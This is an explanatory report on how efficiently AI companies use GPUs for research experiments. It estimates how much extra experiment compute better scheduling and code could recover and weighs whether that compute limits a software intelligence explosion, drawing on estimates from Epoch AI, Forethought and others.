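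Researchers need far fewer GPUs for debugging if they share them than if each holds their own. Suppose twenty researchers each hold an eight-GPU server throughout an eight-hour day and debug on it for two hours. Together they hold 160 GPUs, of which 40 are in use on average. If they debug at different times, a shared pool of ten servers would almost always have one free. That pool has 80 GPUs, half of which would still be idle on average. Runway has a separate queue for debugging, so engineers can test code without competing with training runs.

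Keeping GPUs idle is easier to justify for small jobs than for large ones. At $3 per GPU-hour, for example, an idle eight-GPU server costs $24 an hour, probably less than an hour of a researcher's time. Someone waiting for a server may have other work to do, but debugging is hard to do in pieces. Keeping 1,024 GPUs idle for a large experiment would cost about $3,000 an hour, and the researchers running it can usually plan ahead.

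A scheduler that can preempt jobs quickly leaves fewer GPUs idle, because low-priority jobs can use the spare ones as long as they give them back when someone needs them. When Wang and colleagues removed the assurance measure from DeepShare, GPU utilization stayed about the same or rose slightly, but the average wait for jobs within their team's quota increased from under 15 minutes to about 27.

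## How much experiment compute could be recovered

AI companies spend far more on computing for research and development (R&D) than on the final training runs that produce their released models. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the split at three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
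|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They spent 77–90% of the total on experiments, models they never released, and synthetic data (training material generated by a model).

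Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that about half of its compute that year went to R&D. If final training runs still took a tenth of that half, nearly 800,000 H100-equivalents were used for other R&D.

### How Epoch AI estimated the shares

The Chinese companies' total spending comes from their listing documents. OpenAI's comes from press reports about documents it showed to investors. The reports put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years and counted $2 billion for research compute. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, total R&D compute would be $6 billion and the share spent on final runs would fall to 8%.

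For most models, the cost of the final run comes from the amount of arithmetic it needed:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A run of 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s takes 1.12 million GPU-hours at an MFU of 25%. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs about $2.2 million. The same run would cost $3.7 million at an MFU of 15% and $1.6 million at 35%.

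Denain and Wu had no measured MFU for these models, so they assumed 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. They also assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, and sampled these ranges 50,000 times to see how much the result varied. The middle of their MFU range is about 23%. If MiniMax trained at 40% MFU, its final runs took roughly 13% of R&D spending instead of the estimated 22.6%.

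For reinforcement learning, the article gives an MFU of 5–20% in its main text and 1–10% in its appendix. The geometric midpoints are about 10% and 3%, so the same reinforcement learning would take about three times as many GPU-hours under the appendix's range. It is unclear which range the published shares use.

OpenAI's share depends much less on MFU, because Epoch AI estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5 by multiplying the number of GPUs by training time and price. It used this method because it had better evidence on the cluster than on the number of operations in the training run. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, most of the roughly $480 million that OpenAI spent on final runs.

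MiniMax's higher share is largely due to one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put its cost at $5 million to $51 million, and their median estimate of $18 million is about 40% of the company's spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, close to the other two. That figure is somewhat too low because total R&D spending still includes the research on Hailuo.

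These shares measure spending rather than the amount of computation performed. Denain and Wu warn that experiments probably use GPUs less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, but they don't estimate the difference.

### From spending to arithmetic

In this example, a company uses 10 of every 100 R&D GPU-hours for a flagship run at 40% MFU and the other 90 for experiments at an assumed 15% MFU. Experiments here include all R&D work outside the flagship run.

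- Flagship run: 10 × 40% = 4 hours' worth of arithmetic at peak speed
- Experiments: 90 × 15% = 13.5 hours' worth

The flagship run takes 10% of the company's GPU-hours but does 23% of the arithmetic. For every 100 GPU-hours the company uses, raising its experiments' MFU from 15% to 30% would increase their arithmetic from the equivalent of 13.5 GPU-hours at peak speed to 27. The extra arithmetic would be more than three times what the flagship run does.

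A more general formula for headroom also includes the allocation rate:

headroom = (new allocation rate × new MFU) ÷ (old allocation rate × old MFU) − 1

Raising the allocation rate from 85% to 90% and MFU from 15% to 20% would give 41% more experiment compute. Most of the gain would come from MFU, since raising the allocation rate alone would add only 6%.

The next table keeps the allocation rate fixed and varies the experiments' MFU. The flagship run again has 10% of the GPU-hours and an MFU of 40%.

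| Experiments' MFU now | Flagship run's share of arithmetic | Experiment compute if they reached 40% | Experiment compute if they closed half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 4.0× | 2.5× |
| 15% | 23% | 2.7× | 1.8× |
| 25% | 15% | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| 35% | 11% | 1.1× | 1.07× |

The gain shrinks quickly as experiments approach the flagship's efficiency. Experiments that run at 25% MFU would have to reach 50% to double their compute, and few flagship runs reach that level. Experiments at 35% would have to reach 70%, which isn't achievable in practice.

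No company has published the MFU of its experiments, so nobody can say which row is right. The closest figures are averages over all kinds of training jobs, about 20% in NVIDIA's review of its own clusters and a reported 11% for xAI. These make the 35% row unlikely as a company-wide average but don't separate experiments from large runs.

The 40% target may also be too high, since Reflection's Beam reached only 21%. If experiments on similar mixture-of-experts models run at 15% utilization, matching Beam would yield only 1.4 times as much experiment compute, and closing half the gap would yield 1.2 times.

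### Large experiments and text generation

An average MFU of 15% can cover very different kinds of jobs. The next table combines the approximate shares of GPU time on Meta's larger research cluster with invented MFU figures that average 15%.

| Size of experiment | Share of GPU-hours | Assumed MFU | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 GPUs or more | 66% | 18% | 11.9 points |
| More than one server, but under 256 GPUs | 24% | 11% | 2.6 points |
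| One server or less | 10% | 5% | 0.5 points |

Even if every job on fewer than 256 GPUs reached 40% utilization, the average would rise only to 25.5%, giving 1.7 times as much experiment compute. Raising the large experiments from 18% to 27% would add about 40% to experiment compute, with no change to the small jobs.

The large experiments may have less room to improve than this example assumes, especially if they use a flagship run's tuned software. If their MFU were 35%, the average across all experiments would be about 26%, and raising all of them to 40% would yield only 1.5 times as much useful compute.

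Some R&D work can't approach 40% MFU. Evaluations, synthetic data and reinforcement learning require a model to generate text, and memory speed usually limits generation. If generation takes 30% of experiment GPU-hours at 5% MFU and training takes the rest at 19%, the average is again about 15%. Raising all the training to 40% would then double experiment compute, rather than multiply it by 2.7 as in the earlier table.

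### Why the gains from different remedies don't multiply

Two remedies often recover the same idle time. In a 10-millisecond training step, the GPU might compute for 4 milliseconds, wait 3 for data, and wait 3 for the CPU to launch kernels.

- Removing the wait for data makes the job 1.4 times as fast.
- Removing the launch overhead also makes it 1.4 times as fast.
- Removing both makes it 2.5 times as fast, because only the 4 milliseconds of computing remain.
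- Running a second copy of the original job on the same GPU could double the number of steps per second, because two copies need the GPU for only 8 of every 10 milliseconds.

Multiplying the two speedups from tuning gives 2.0, less than the true 2.5. But after both fixes, the GPU has no idle time left for a second copy to use. Tuning and sharing together therefore yield about 2.5 times the original throughput, far below the 5 that multiplying them would suggest. (Sharing could still add something if each kernel left many of the SMs empty.)

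The gains from better scheduling and better code overlap less, since scheduling affects the allocation rate and code affects MFU. But the extra jobs a scheduler fits in may be less efficient than the ones already running.

Closing even half the gap to 40% utilization would be ambitious. Starting from 15%, it would take an average speedup of 83% across all experiments, while Amazon's tuning agent sped up three of the five public recipes described earlier by 17–34%. A company would have to combine tuning with sharing and fixes for simple faults. Closing half the gap would double its experiment compute only if its experiments started at 13% or less.

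A plausible gain is therefore about 1.2 to 1.8 times. Both figures assume that experiments run at 15% utilization and that half the gap to the flagship run can be closed. The lower figure uses a flagship run like Beam's, at 21%, and the higher one uses a flagship run at 40%. The range is a guess that depends on the assumed 15%. If experiments run at 25% instead, the same calculation gives 1.3 times for a flagship run at 40% and no gain for one at 21%.

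### More experiments or faster ones

Faster code and GPU sharing can add the same throughput but affect research differently. If tuning makes an experiment twice as fast, the researcher can get the answer in half the time, run two experiments in the original time, or run one twice as large. Sharing a GPU only lets her run more experiments at once, and each one usually takes longer.

Suppose a researcher has four GPUs and each experiment takes 10 hours with a GPU to itself. If two experiments share a GPU, both finish in 15 hours. Her project has five rounds, and she needs the results of each round to design the next.

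| Experiments needed per round | Time for five rounds without sharing | Time for five rounds with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 hours | 75 hours |
| 8 | 100 hours | 75 hours |

Sharing raises the GPUs' maximum throughput by a third whether she runs four or eight experiments per round. With eight, it saves her about a day. With four, she would do better to leave the extra capacity unused unless someone else has jobs queued.

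Raising the allocation rate from 85% to 95% would add 12% to experiment compute but make waits much longer. The target allocation rate in the headroom formula should therefore be well below 100%, unless a company can fill its spare GPUs with jobs that it can stop quickly.

### Does experiment compute limit automated research?

The value of extra experiment compute depends on how much a shortage of it limits progress, a central question in the debate over automated AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI systems that improve AI software could make progress faster and faster without additional hardware, which they call a software intelligence explosion. The main objection is that researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, so no matter how many AI researchers a company had, they would have to wait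 for GPUs.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a formal version of this objection. It uses a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

speed of progress = (½ × Kᵖ + ½ × Lᵖ)^(1/p)

K is experiment compute and L is cognitive labor, human or AI. Both equal 1 today. The number p describes how well one can replace the other. If p is negative, they are complements, and the speed of progress cannot exceed 2^(−1/p) × K however much labor there is.

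Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a p of −0.4. At that value, unlimited AI labor could make software progress only about 6 times as fast as today. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives maximum speeds of about 2 to 100 times today's.

Forethought, a research organization, thinks these estimates overstate the bottleneck. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, but automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also describe adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. AI researchers could design better experiments and stop hopeless ones early, and more efficient algorithms would let the same GPUs run more experiments at a given level of capability. Forethought thinks p is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

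Critics reply that small experiments may not be enough. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* says a key question in the debate is whether algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but not at large scale.

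Small experiments can also underestimate a method. In a comparison that Epoch AI cites, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design, at 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

Forethought responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers can run far fewer experiments near the size of the largest models than they could ten years ago. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed. This is a reasonable argument against an absolute limit. It doesn't rule out that more large experiments would have sped up progress, because the number of researchers and their total compute also grew during those years.

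The two organizations' forecasts differ less than their arguments do. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year without more hardware. The Epoch AI article predicts strong compute bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance of a similar outcome.

### What the company data can settle

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labor can replace compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that would suggest that labor and compute are good substitutes.

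Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in compute per employee when the relative price of labor rises by 1%. Above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers from the same 27 observations:

- When they counted total research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.
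- When they counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, it was −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, where extra labor is useless without more experiments.

The data don't show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of near-frontier experiments, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the question as unsettled.

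*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates how much compute contributes to research from the share of research money that companies spend on it. This method assumes that the market for GPUs and researchers is competitive. Ho and Whitfill put the share at about two-thirds, based on a guess about how companies divide their spending. In their model, doubling experiment compute without adding researchers therefore raises research effort by a factor of 2^0.67, or about 1.6.

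Compute may not be the only limit on research progress. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), five researchers raised data as a constraint, and two thought telling good ideas from bad ones was harder than generating them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling all the inputs to research might not double progress, because two teams may discover the same thing.

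### What a one-time gain would change

Doubling experiment compute would have a similar effect today under all these views, but the effect would differ greatly between them if AI labor became abundant. This table applies Forethought's formula, which weights compute and labor equally.

| View | Speed of progress with today's labor | Speed of progress with unlimited AI labor |
|---|---|---|
| Complements, p = −0.4 | 1.4 times as fast | 2 times as fast: the maximum rises from about 6 to 11 times today's speed |
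| Weak complements, p = −0.2 | 1.4 times as fast | 2 times as fast: the maximum rises from 32 to 64 times today's speed |
| In between, p = 0 | 1.4 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Substitutes, elasticity 2.58 | 1.5 times as fast | almost no difference |

Better utilization therefore matters most if the skeptics are right that experiments will hold back AI researchers. If labor can easily replace compute, the gain loses its value as AI labor grows.

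Each of these gains would be a one-time increase. Ho and Whitfill's growth rates imply that OpenAI's research effort was growing about 3.2-fold a year, through more compute and more staff. Doubling experiment compute would increase research effort 1.6-fold, equivalent to about five months of that growth. The more plausible 1.2- to 1.8-fold increase in experiment compute would be equivalent to one to four months. The company would stay that far ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

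Buying hardware has recently brought larger gains. OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, doubling roughly every six months. Utilization matters more when a company can't buy more GPUs, as in a software intelligence explosion, where hardware is fixed by definition. But doubling experiment compute is small compared with the 100,000-fold software improvement in Forethought's definition of such an explosion.

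A one-time gain also has little effect on whether an explosion happens. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised R&D productivity by at least 15%. It roughly estimates that each point actually raises productivity by 9%. More experiment compute raises productivity once but doesn't directly change how much each further point adds. It could raise the 9% somewhat if compute and labor are complements, because each AI researcher would have more GPUs to work with.

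Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found an intelligence explosion in 49% of his simulations. His conditions for an explosion depend on how quickly AI improves as research accumulates, and don't include the amount of compute. However, the compute in his model runs the AI researchers. He deliberately leaves out compute for experiments, so the 49% doesn't count against the argument that experiment compute is a bottleneck.

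Algorithmic progress can continue to reduce the compute that experiments need, while utilization has a ceiling. But utilization has an advantage if experiments near the size of the largest models are the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu measure the supply of such experiments as research compute divided by the compute of the flagship run. A better algorithm makes both more efficient, so the ratio stays the same, but better utilization of experiments raises only the research compute. In the 100-hour example, raising the experiments' MFU from 15% to 30% increases their total arithmetic from the equivalent of 3.4 flagship runs to 6.8.

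That advantage depends on which experiments become more efficient. Fitting more small jobs onto each GPU would raise the total but wouldn't help large experiments unless it freed whole servers for them. Faster training code for jobs on hundreds of GPUs would help them directly.

Companies could find out how much experiment compute matters to them. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many software improvements they find. A company that already plans to tune its experiments could run a similar test by randomly choosing which teams to help first.
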